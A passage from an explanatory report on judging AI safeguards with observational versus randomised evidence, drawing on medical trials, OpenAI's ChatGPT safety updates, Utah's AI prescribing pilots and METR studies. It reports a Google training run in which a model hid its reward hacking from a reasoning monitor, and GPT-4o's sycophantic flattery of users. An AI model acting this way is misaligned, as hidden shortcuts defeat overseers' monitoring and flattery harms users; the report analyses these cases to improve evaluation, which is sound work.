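| Late step, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The better method gave typical effects three to five times too large, and the other did far worse. The experiments were very large, so sample size cannot explain the errors. Even with thousands of recorded features, the data apparently left out much of what determined who saw an advertisement and who was about to buy something.

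The errors also ran mostly in one direction, unlike those in medicine. Doctors' choices can bias a study either way, and over hundreds of drugs the errors roughly cancel. An advertising system targets likely buyers in every campaign, so the errors don't cancel. Studies of AI safeguards could easily have the same problem. Software that sends only the most worrying conversations to a human reviewer selects in the same direction every time, so a hundred such comparisons might all have similar errors.

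Advertising is a hard case for observational studies partly because its effects are small. A bias of 19 percentage points can easily hide a true increase of 5%. If a safeguard prevented 80% of some harm, a bias of that size would distort the estimate but would not change the conclusion that the safeguard works. Observational data are therefore better for confirming very large effects than for detecting modest ones, unless the bias is also very large.

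### When the two kinds of study are more likely to agree

In RCT-DUPLICATE, the strongest predictor of agreement was how closely the observational study copied the trial. Toews and colleagues likewise suggest checking for differences in patients, treatments and outcomes before attributing a disagreement to study design. However, Salcher-Konrad and colleagues scored how well the two kinds of study matched on these features and found no systematic link between the scores and how widely the results diverged. This may be because scoring similarity is a coarser approach than designing an observational study to copy a particular trial.

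The discrepancies in Salcher-Konrad and colleagues' data also varied much less when the outcome was death than when it was a symptom or a laboratory measurement. If the average bias were the same as for all drugs, the range for a true odds ratio of 0.80 would shrink from 0.46–1.26 to about 0.61–0.94. But the Impella cohorts got the direction of the effect wrong even though their outcome was death.

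Propensity scores seem to help somewhat. The gap between observational and trial results varied less among studies that used them, and Toews and colleagues found small discrepancies in studies that did not use them, or did not make clear whether they had, but no clear discrepancy in those that did. Propensity scores can't correct for the main reason for treatment if the records lack it, as the Facebook and Impella cases show. It is probably more useful to ask why some people got the treatment and others didn't, and whether anyone recorded the reason. An observational study may come close to a trial if the choice depended mostly on habit or on what was in stock, but it probably won't if the choice depended on somebody's judgement of how things were about to turn out.

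All these rates come from a selected sample, since researchers can compare the two kinds of study only where both exist. Salcher-Konrad and colleagues used questions for which somebody had thought the studies similar enough to pool, and they warn that this may have excluded the worst disagreements. RCT-DUPLICATE used trials that looked possible to imitate with observational data. A treatment that looks useless or harmful in observational studies may also never get a trial, so nobody would find out if those studies were wrong. DanGer Shock took ten years to enroll its 355 patients, while repeated cohort studies suggested that the Impella pump increased deaths. If the investigators had given up, the Impella would not appear in any list of disagreements.

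## What deployment data say about AI safeguards

Public evidence about AI safeguards in ordinary use mostly comes from simpler designs than the matched cohort studies used in cardiology. A company compares two periods, counts the actions its safeguard took, or runs a pilot without a comparison group. These records can support some claims well, but they usually can't show that fewer people came to harm.

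### ChatGPT before and after retraining

OpenAI's October 2025 report on its retrained ChatGPT model is among the more detailed accounts. The company estimated that replies falling short of its guides became 65 to 80% less common. OpenAI measured the change on live traffic, on difficult test conversations that software scored, and on replies that clinicians rated:

| Subject | Live traffic, bad replies | Difficult tests, good replies | Clinicians, bad replies |
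|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | Down 65% | Up from 27% to 92% | Down 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | Down 65% | Up from 77% to 91% | Down 52% |
| Emotional reliance | Down about 80% | Up from 50% to 97% | Down 42% |

The live-traffic figures and the difficult tests compare the new model with the version of GPT-5 it replaced. The clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model, so their figures also include any difference between GPT-4o and the first GPT-5. The first GPT-5 already replied well in 77% of the difficult tests on suicide and self-harm, so part of the 52% improvement the clinicians found in that area may predate the retraining.

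Only the first column describes real conversations, and it gives relative changes without the underlying rates. A 65% fall could take bad replies from 20% of sensitive conversations to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%, and anyone deciding whether the model is now safe enough needs to know the actual rates.

The retraining also coincided with other changes. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI credits the 65% fall to both the improved model and additional safeguards it introduced over the same period. Rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models may also have changed the mix of conversations that the default model handled.

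*Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* recommends that before-and-after studies at least report the earlier trend and any change in who was using the system. OpenAI's report gives neither, though the omission probably matters less here than it would in a hospital. A released model does not normally keep learning as people use it, so the old version's replies could have improved only if the conversations had changed. To cut bad replies by 65%, the conversations would have had to change enormously within about two months. The new model also did better on the difficult tests, which gave both models the same conversations. It almost certainly follows OpenAI's guides better than the old one did, but by how much is uncertain.

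It is less clear how much following the guides improves a reply. OpenAI used the same guides to teach the model and track its performance, and a model trained on a set of rules will do well when software scores it by those rules. In the difficult tests on psychosis and mania, the share of bad replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while the clinicians saw a drop of 39%. The different starting points explain some of that gap, but perhaps not all of it.

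The clinicians' ratings are a useful check, but any two clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77% of the time. If the disagreements were random, they would make the difference between any two models look smaller than it is, so the true improvement could be larger than 39%.

Reply quality is also only a surrogate outcome. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* notes that researchers often choose an outcome because a platform already records it, and asks them to explain what evidence connects that outcome to people's welfare. Here the only connection is the clinical judgement that a reply that gently disputes a delusion and suggests calling a doctor is surely better than one that plays along. A pump that restores the circulation also seemed certain to save lives, but ECLS-SHOCK showed no reduction in deaths at 30 days.

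OpenAI reports no data on suicide attempts, hospital admissions or even whether users contacted the services that ChatGPT recommended. It would struggle to collect such data because it does not hold its users' medical records. The conversations are an incomplete substitute. Someone who stops writing after receiving a hotline number may have called it, given up or moved to another chatbot, and all three look the same in the logs.

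### The May 2026 update

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further changes. The company trained ChatGPT to notice danger that builds gradually over a long conversation. OpenAI also introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. It keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

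This time OpenAI reported gains only on internal tests, without live-traffic figures like those it gave in October. In long conversations, safe replies improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases where a user might hurt someone else. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the gains on the current default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, were 39% and 52% respectively.

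OpenAI again leaves out the underlying rates, but if the 50% means that the share of safe replies rose by half, then at most two-thirds of the replies in those tests were safe before the update. Yet in October 2025 the company had estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations, on a set of cases it had chosen because the models were likely to fail.

Both figures can be right, because the newer tests concentrate on danger that becomes clear only over time. But the 95% covered only the failures that OpenAI had thought to include, so a reader who took it as a description of ChatGPT in general would have been badly misled.

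The default model had also changed since October, so the live-traffic results describe a product that most users no longer have. OpenAI tested its new measures on several models to see whether the gains would last. That is a sensible response to the doubt in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* about whether safeguards will keep up with more capable systems, but the check was limited to the company's own tests.

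### A misleading indicator in a Google training run

An accident at Google shows how training against a measure can make it useless. The accident happened during training, so it is not deployment data, but companies that monitor AI systems in use rely on similar indicators. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's approach to the new model's safety. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives details of the accident in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

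In reward hacking, a model finds a shortcut that earns a good score without properly doing the task. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a planned shortcut often appears there. In a small training run that was not used for any released model, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its finished solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who tracked only the words in the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working.

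Suppose that the model took 1,000 shortcuts in some period at the start, and that the number grew in line with the signs in its solutions. The figures then work out roughly as follows:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

By this estimate, silent shortcuts quadrupled while openly mentioned ones fell by only about 10%, so the 61% fall in telltale words overstated even the decline in openly mentioned shortcuts. The estimate is rough because a suspicious feature in a solution does not always mean that the model cheated.

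Google could compare this with a similar run after it had removed the reasoning from view, in which mentions of hacking stayed about level. The comparison makes it likely that the penalty, and not just longer training, caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts. But with only one run on each side, nobody can tell how much such results vary between runs.

The ChatGPT retraining carries a milder version of this risk. A model could learn the phrases its guides reward, such as a suggestion to call a friend, without getting better at recognising who is in danger. The clinicians' ratings make it unlikely that this explains the whole improvement, but a company with only the automatic scores could not rule it out.

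### Flags, refusals and account bans

AI developers also publish transparency reports with their own counts of flagged messages, refused requests or banned accounts. Any comparison is with the previous period. A rising count may not show that a safeguard is effective or that misuse is getting worse, though readers often treat it as proof of one or the other.

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, find that counts of infections and arrests likewise reflect both behaviour and detection. They add that collecting more records of the same kind cannot separate the two.

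For an AI company the relationship looks like this:

flags = harmful messages × share detected + false alarms

When harmful messages are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, which is 500 in a million. If detection software caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged one in every thousand of the others, it would flag about 1,450 messages, and fewer than a third of them would be real cases.

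Now suppose engineers make the software slightly more cautious, and it wrongly flags two in every thousand. The total rises to about 2,450, an increase of 69%, although users are writing the same things as before. OpenAI compares its own detection system to a test for a rare disease, which may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Refusal counts are even harder to interpret. They rise if more people ask for something dangerous, if the model gets better at recognising such requests, or if it starts refusing harmless ones. The number of bans depends on how strict the rules are and how many staff enforce them. One user who opens ten accounts can produce ten bans, while someone who switches to a competitor's chatbot is no longer counted but is just as dangerous as before.

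A developer can partly solve the problem by measuring detection separately, with staff planting messages they know to be harmful and counting how many the system catches. If it catches 60% of them in January and 80% in June, and correctly flags 600 real messages in January and 800 in June, then users sent about 1,000 harmful messages in each month. This works only if the planted messages resemble the real ones, and people trying to avoid detection will keep finding wordings that staff did not think of. Mukundan and colleagues call in general terms for this sort of additional evidence when records alone are ambiguous.

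Without it, the counts show mainly that a safeguard is running and how often it acts. The number of accounts a company bans is more like the number of patients doctors put on ECMO than the number who survived because of it.

### Incident databases

Developers control their own logs, so outsiders rely heavily on public incident collections. The AI Incident Database accepts submitted reports, and the OECD's incidents monitor gathers news articles automatically. Both depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover.

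Neither has a denominator, the number of uses in which an incident could have happened. If recorded chatbot incidents double in a year, from 100 to 200, while conversations triple, the recorded rate per conversation falls by a third. That seems to suggest that the safeguards companies introduced that year helped.

But journalists may have lost interest. If one incident in ten reached the news in the first year and one in twenty in the second, the true number rose from 1,000 to 4,000 and the rate per conversation rose by a third. To estimate the rate, a researcher would need to know the amount of use and the chance that an incident gets reported, and the databases contain neither. News articles often leave out which safeguards were active, so even a perfect count would be hard to connect to any particular safeguard.

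The databases are good for showing that something can happen. If a company claims that its filter cannot be bypassed, one well-documented bypass refutes the claim. A year without a recorded incident is much weaker evidence for the claim, since people may not have tried to bypass the filter, or may have succeeded without anyone noticing.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is taking a more cautious approach to AI that prescribes medicines, loosening supervision in steps. In one pilot, an app from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne to adults, with prices starting at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes how the supervision works.

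For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a sample once a week. The pilot ends in October 2027.

The safeguard here is the physician's review. In the first stage, the records can show what the AI recommended for every patient and what the physician did with the recommendation. Hospital records on ECMO never contained comparable information. Utah officials can see which prescriptions would have gone out without the review, but not how the patients would have fared on them.

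The samples are small, however. Nolla Health states that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If physicians reject four of the first 100, the true rejection rate could be from about 1% to 10%. At a 4% rejection rate, physicians would disagree with about 20 of the next 500 prescriptions, but only after patients had received them.

Agreement is also a lenient test of quality, because a physician may approve a reasonable recommendation even if they would have chosen something else. The 96% agreement rate may therefore reflect deference as much as quality. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another far less often, although judging a reply to a suicidal person is much harder than choosing an acne cream from a short list.

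Rare harms could easily go unseen. When no patient in a group has a serious reaction, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate at three divided by the number of patients. After 500 patients without a serious reaction, the true rate could still be about 0.6%, or one in 167. A reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 would probably not occur among the first 500.

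The published descriptions of the pilot mention no comparison group. That would matter little if the state wanted only to find practical problems. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* considers pilots good for that purpose but warns against drawing firm conclusions about effectiveness from them. People tend to seek treatment when their acne is at its worst, so many of Nolla's patients will get better whatever the app prescribes.

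Comparing the stages would not help much either, because each has different patients and physicians check for errors differently as supervision changes. If 2% of 1,000 prescriptions are wrong and physicians check a tenth of them, they will find about two errors instead of 20. Multiplying by ten corrects for this if the sample is random, but not if reviewers favour or skip cases that look unusual.

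The pilot also has several safeguards at once. The system can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, and it does not handle severe acne. If the year passes without serious harm, these restrictions may be the reason, so the result would be a poor reason to drop physician review from an AI that prescribes more dangerous drugs.

An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew patients' existing prescriptions. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* lists 192 drugs covered, for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If none of those 1,250 patients suffered serious harm, the upper limit on the rate of serious harm would be about one in 400, which is still high for something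 as routine as renewing a prescription. As with the acne app, the restrictions should keep the risk low. Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the system from issuing new prescriptions, renewing addictive drugs or changing anyone's treatment.

MeriTalk SLG reports that the state plans to measure more than errors in this pilot, including whether patients keep taking their medicines, how satisfied they are and what the pilot costs. The declared aim is to show that well-regulated AI can improve adherence and prevent avoidable hospital visits. Testing for those effects requires a comparison group, and patients who let their prescriptions lapse would be a poor one. People who make the effort to renew through a new service are probably more conscientious about their medicines, and would look healthier even if the service did nothing.

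### Prevalence, new harms and side effects

Deployment data are often the only way to answer some important questions that don't need a comparison group, such as how common a problem is. OpenAI estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seem unusually attached to the chatbot. These groups overlap somewhat.

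No laboratory test could have produced these figures, because testers write their own conversations. The figures are uncertain, and OpenAI warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.01% of messages, so a random sample of 100,000 messages would contain only about ten. Even if reviewers made no mistakes, the confidence interval for that count would run from about five to 18. A company therefore has to use software to search far more messages, and the software's false alarms become a problem.

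Real use also reveals harms that nobody had planned to test for. OpenAI looks at real conversations to find where risks emerge, and in October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future models. Records of use were enough to justify that decision, because a company can start testing whether a chatbot encourages delusions without knowing exactly how often it does so or what would have happened otherwise.

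Deployment data are also good for detecting side effects, especially when a safeguard applies to everyone but protects only a few. Suppose a new filter wrongly interrupts 1% of users who are in no danger. Among a million users, of whom 1,500 show signs of suicidal intent, it would wrongly interrupt almost 10,000. Problems on that scale show up quickly in complaints and abandoned conversations. If these double within an hour of the filter's release and return to normal when engineers switch it off, there is little doubt that the filter caused the increase.

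For its safety summaries, OpenAI looked for such side effects in internal tests instead. People had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with the summaries and without them. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. That average could hide a few serious errors, such as a summary that wrongly records a threat of violence. The person it describes might notice only that ChatGPT had become unusually cautious.

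## Randomised experiments on AI systems and their users

### Voice and text conversations with ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports on two OpenAI studies of the emotional use of ChatGPT, an analysis of deployment data and a randomised trial run with the MIT Media Lab. Their results conflict on whether people become more emotionally involved with the chatbot when they talk to it aloud.

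For the first study, software checked 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024 for 25 signs of emotional involvement, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. Most of the signs appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text ones. Someone worried about emotional reliance could reasonably have concluded that voice makes users more emotionally involved, and that restricting it would protect them.

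The trial recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed it. Each participant got a ChatGPT account and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each account to offer text only, a professional and emotionally distant voice, or a voice that was more engaging than usual. They also randomly assigned participants to get personal topics to discuss each day, impersonal topics or none.

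| Question | Live use of ChatGPT | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Do voice conversations contain more emotional signs than text? | Yes, 3 to 10 times as often for most signs | No clear difference |
| Do heavy users show more emotional signs? | Yes, more than twice as often for some signs | Yes, but participants chose how long to spend |
| Did users become lonelier or less sociable? | Not measured | Less lonely and less sociable, with no chatbot-free group for comparison |

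Phang and colleagues infer that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. This self-selection resembles confounding by indication in medicine. If the inference is right, restricting voice would mostly have moved emotional conversations into text.

The trial could have missed a real effect of voice, because it did not reproduce ordinary use. About two-thirds of the participants had to discuss set topics, and nearly 70% had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before. People in the voice groups could also still type, because OpenAI could not switch text off for them. Among participants who could choose their own topics, those with the engaging voice made more small talk, so voice did seem to change some conversations. Still, an effect as large as the one in the live data should have been clear in the trial, so selection probably explains most of that apparent effect.

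The two studies' agreement about heavy users is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody randomised how long people spent with the chatbot. In the trial, people who spent longer on it tended to socialise less by the end, but those who socialised less at the start also tended to spend longer on it. The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was −0.22, so time spent accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that change.

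*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the trial's full results, in which voice users ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users, after adjustment for how long each person used it. That adjustment weakens the randomised comparison, because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, users of the distant voice 5.56 and users of the engaging voice 6.16. Someone who types to a chatbot for six minutes a day is therefore keener than most text users, while someone who talks to the engaging voice for six minutes is about average, so comparing the two brings back a difference in motivation that randomisation had removed.

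Another weakness is that 61% of recruits did not complete the trial. The nine final groups were similar in size, with an average of 109 people and a minimum of 99, so no version of the chatbot seems to have driven away far more people than the others. But different kinds of people may have left each group. The overall fall in loneliness is even less informative, because it is only a before-and-after comparison. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could have caused it.

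### Developers who believed AI had made them faster

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 in which the participants badly misjudged their own results. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks in advance and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task, with even odds, to allow or forbid the use of AI.

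Setting the task list first made the outcome harder to distort. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or completed changes, and AI can raise both without helping developers get more done, for instance by writing wordier code. METR instead compared the time developers recorded for each task, and most developers also recorded their screens.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had also predicted savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

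These developers had worked under both conditions and logged their own hours, yet they still got the direction of the effect wrong. One reason may be that they did each task under only one condition, so they never saw how long it would have taken under the other. Similarly, people who say that a chatbot's warning stopped them from doing something dangerous never saw what they would have done without it.

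The slowdown itself is now mainly of historical interest. The trial covered only a few developers, who knew their code extremely well and used the AI tools of early 2025. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, found evidence that five had contributed, and warned that the result might not hold in other settings or for later models. People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. Lobentanzer describes a trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in which participants finished a standard task 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%.

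### When participants will not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with better AI tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the researchers no longer trust this design. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced completion time by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase, and by 4% for the new developers, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

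The true benefit was probably larger. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some people who might otherwise have accepted the restriction.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 20% of the total time. If the developer keeps three of the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving will be only about 7%. Randomisation still gives an unbiased estimate for the seven remaining tasks, but they no longer represent the developer's work.

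Other problems affected the randomised comparison itself. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks if they could not use AI for them, and one finished none of these tasks. Others ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

The refusals show that developers valued AI highly, but not how much time it saved them. In the first trial, developers thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down. METR is probably right that AI was helping more by early 2026, since it also relied on interviews and the tools had improved considerably, but the size of the gain is much less certain. In a later METR survey, 349 technical workers reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, but METR gives reasons to be sceptical of the size of those figures.

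One way to avoid the refusals is to give everyone AI and randomise which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training an AI model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used a single task and cannot show how either model compares with working unaided, though a trial of an AI safeguard would not need that comparison.

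### AI scribes and the benefits people expected

Doctors have had similar experiences with AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and draft the notes. Microsoft advertised that its scribe, DAX, saved an average of five minutes per appointment. Lobentanzer's review describes a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that randomly assigned 238 doctors to DAX, Nabla (a rival scribe) or neither. Nabla cut the time spent on notes by 9.5% (confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX cut it by 1.7% (confidence interval from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase).

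Researchers had also studied DAX in a matched cohort of 99 doctors and other clinicians. Documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient, or about 15%, which is outside the trial's interval. The cohort study seems to have exaggerated the benefit.

But the two studies may not conflict. Doctors in the trial used the scribes for only about a third of appointments, and about 15% of those who had one never used it. If the scribe saved time only when a doctor used it, dividing 1.7% by a third gives a saving of about 5% per appointment with DAX, and the interval extends to nearly 30%. The trial therefore shows a hospital manager what happens when doctors get DAX, but it is much weaker evidence of how well DAX works for a doctor who uses it every time. The studies also measured slightly different kinds of time.

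Both results are far below the advertised five minutes, a saving that would have eliminated almost all documentation time in the cohort. Lobentanzer suggests the advertised figure covered more of a doctor's work than the notes alone, so it may not have been false, but buyers could learn little from it about what the trial measured. The cohort study also found clinicians spent more time on records after hours, so some of the saving may be work that moved to the evening.

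Doctors' impressions were again a poor guide to whether they had saved time. In an observational study of 252 doctors with AI scribes, 86.5% thought they were spending less time on documentation, but those who thought so were no more likely than the others to have saved time.

The review also covers a hospital warning system, which is closer to an AI safeguard. The Epic Sepsis Model is meant to alert staff to patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer had reported accuracy scores between 0.76 and 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it scored 0.63. At a working alert threshold, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, so its alerts could not have helped them. The study was not a randomised trial and does not show whether the alerts helped the other third.

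### The flattering model that passed its A/B test

The failures described so far came from selection, missing participants or mistaken impressions. OpenAI had a different problem in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

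OpenAI had run an A/B test with a small share of its users before the release. The test measured how often they gave replies a thumbs up or thumbs down, which of two replies they preferred, and how they used the product. The results were good, as were those of the company's automated tests. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead.

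OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had shown that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test may well have measured users' approval accurately, but the mistake was to treat that approval as evidence that the model was good for people.

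An invented example shows how approval can rise because a model does harm. Suppose each model has a million conversations, and in 10,000 of them the user is about to do something reckless, such as stopping a vital medicine. The old model argues with these users and gets a thumbs up from 40% of them, while the new one encourages them and gets a thumbs up from 80%. In all other conversations, both models get a thumbs up 70% of the time. Overall approval rises from 69.7% to 70.1%, and the whole increase comes from the conversations in which the new model does harm. With so many conversations, a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so a bigger test would only make the company more confident in the wrong model.

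Early survival in ECLS-SHOCK was also a misleading outcome, but the apparent benefit mostly faded by day 30. Approval can be more misleading, because if people like being told they are right, they will rate a chatbot more highly for bad advice that agrees with them.

OpenAI had made this more likely by adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal, because a model trained partly to win approval is likely to do well in a test that measures approval. The company thinks that adding the ratings, together with other changes, weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

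The test may also have been too short. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, where the company admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback. Lobentanzer cites a randomised trial that shows why timing matters. Students who had used ChatGPT as a study aid scored 57.5% on a surprise test 45 days later, while the others scored 68.5%. A survey of the ChatGPT users while they were studying could easily have found that they liked the help.

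The testers were right this time, but OpenAI does not report how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine, so this case does not show that companies should trust testers' instincts over A/B tests. Randomisation was not the problem either, because the same A/B test might have revealed the sycophancy if OpenAI had scored a sample of replies from both groups for it. OpenAI has since promised to add such checks and to block a release over the model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good. It also plans to let some users volunteer to try new models early, which could reveal problems sooner, although volunteers may not resemble other users.

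Approval and usage are especially poor outcomes for judging AI safeguards. A chatbot that disagrees with users, suggests a break or refers them to a crisis line may well get lower ratings and shorter conversations even if it protects them. A company that kept only the changes that did well on these measures would tend to discard its safeguards. It might also prefer the engaging voice from the OpenAI and MIT trial, which people used over 40% longer each day than text.

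### A trial of a more distant chatbot

The OpenAI and MIT trial measured more suitable outcomes, including loneliness and emotional dependence. It also tested a distant chatbot voice, which resembled a safeguard. If an emotionally engaging chatbot makes people dependent on it, a more professional one should protect them.

The results do not support that idea. After adjustment for time spent, people with either voice were slightly less dependent on the chatbot than text users, by about 0.07 points with the distant voice and 0.11 with the engaging one on a scale from 1 to 5. Among heavy users, the distant voice was associated with less socialising and more compulsive use of the chatbot than text. The engaging voice expressed more emotion, but users did not clearly express more in response.

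This is weak evidence against the safeguard, partly because these results were adjusted for time spent. Most participants also had little dependence to reduce, with an average score of 1.45 after the first week, and four weeks of short daily chats may be too short for an attachment to form. A trial in people already attached to a chatbot could turn out differently. In this trial, though, participants who began with high dependence improved more with the engaging voice than with text, the opposite of what a supporter of distant chatbots would expect.

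The researchers measured loneliness and socialising before the trial began, but they didn't measure dependence and compulsive use until the end of week one. If the distant voice had reduced dependence within days, the lower score would have become the baseline, and the analysis would have missed some of the benefit.

None of these trials tested a warning, a break reminder or a referral to a crisis line. They therefore cannot show whether such measures reduce harm, or whether OpenAI's before-and-after figures for its own safeguards are close to what a randomised trial would find.

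### What the 2026 principles require

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines for trials of this kind, several of which address the problems above. Researchers should collect starting measurements before randomisation, which would have avoided the problem with dependence scores. They should choose one main outcome in advance, because someone with many outcomes to choose from can usually find one that looks good. They should also look for harms, including over-reliance, loss of skill and psychological effects, using the same methods in both groups, and report them even when the differences could be due to chance.

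Other guidelines deal with problems in testing AI that are rare in drug trials. A company can update a model halfway through a trial, so researchers should fix the version and record it. People in the control group can often open another chatbot, so researchers should track what everyone uses, though the main analysis should still be by intention to treat. The two groups should see otherwise identical screens, because the effect of a better layout could be mistaken for the effect of a better model. People who grade the results should not know which group produced them.

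Researchers often accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. The principles also lower this threshold to 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, because false findings in a young field can mislead later research and decisions about releasing AI systems. The confidence interval from METR's first trial implies a figure of about 3%, so the slowdown it found would miss the lower threshold and count as suggestive.

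The stricter standard requires larger trials. The guidelines suggest planning for fairly small effects, of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ). To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3, a trial needs about 175 people per group under the usual standard and about 300 under the stricter one. Testing whether the effect differs between two kinds of user takes roughly four times as many people. This is a serious obstacle to testing AI safeguards that protect a small minority, such as people at risk of suicide.

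A strict standard can also mislead in the other direction if readers take a trial that fails to find harm at the 0.5% level as showing that a system is safe. The principles warn against this reading and suggest equivalence tests for claims that two versions are about equally good. In these tests, researchers decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then check whether the data rule it out.

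Nobody has yet tested whether trials that follow the framework give more reliable answers. The framework covers only effects on people, and it was written mainly for trials that compare people with and without AI, not for trials of safeguards.

A simple template for stating a trial's result names the people studied, what chance assigned them to, the outcome, the comparison and the period. For OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o, the statement would be roughly that, among a small share of ChatGPT users, assignment to the new model improved ratings and other signs of approval during the test, compared with the old model. Even if true, that statement contains no information about whether the new model was safe to release.

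## Limits of randomisation for AI safeguards, and designs that work around them

In some ways a company can test an AI safeguard far more easily than a hospital can test ECMO. ECLS-SHOCK needed 44 hospitals and more than three years to randomise 420 patients. A chatbot company can randomise a million users between two versions of its product with a few lines of code, often using software it already has for A/B testing other features.

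Engineers can also run the same input through the system with and without the safeguard, which no doctor can do with a patient. They can do this for a thousand past messages and compare the replies. Chatbot replies are usually partly random, so each version has to be run several times on each message, but for a single reply this comes close to observing the counterfactual.

Replay shows how the safeguard changes the output, but not what the user does next. If a user wrote 20 messages and a filter would have changed the reply to the fifth, the last 15 don't show how the user would have responded to the changed reply. The user might have calmed down, argued, or closed the app and asked a different chatbot. A second AI model can play the user, but the result depends on how well it imitates someone in distress, or someone trying to get round a filter.

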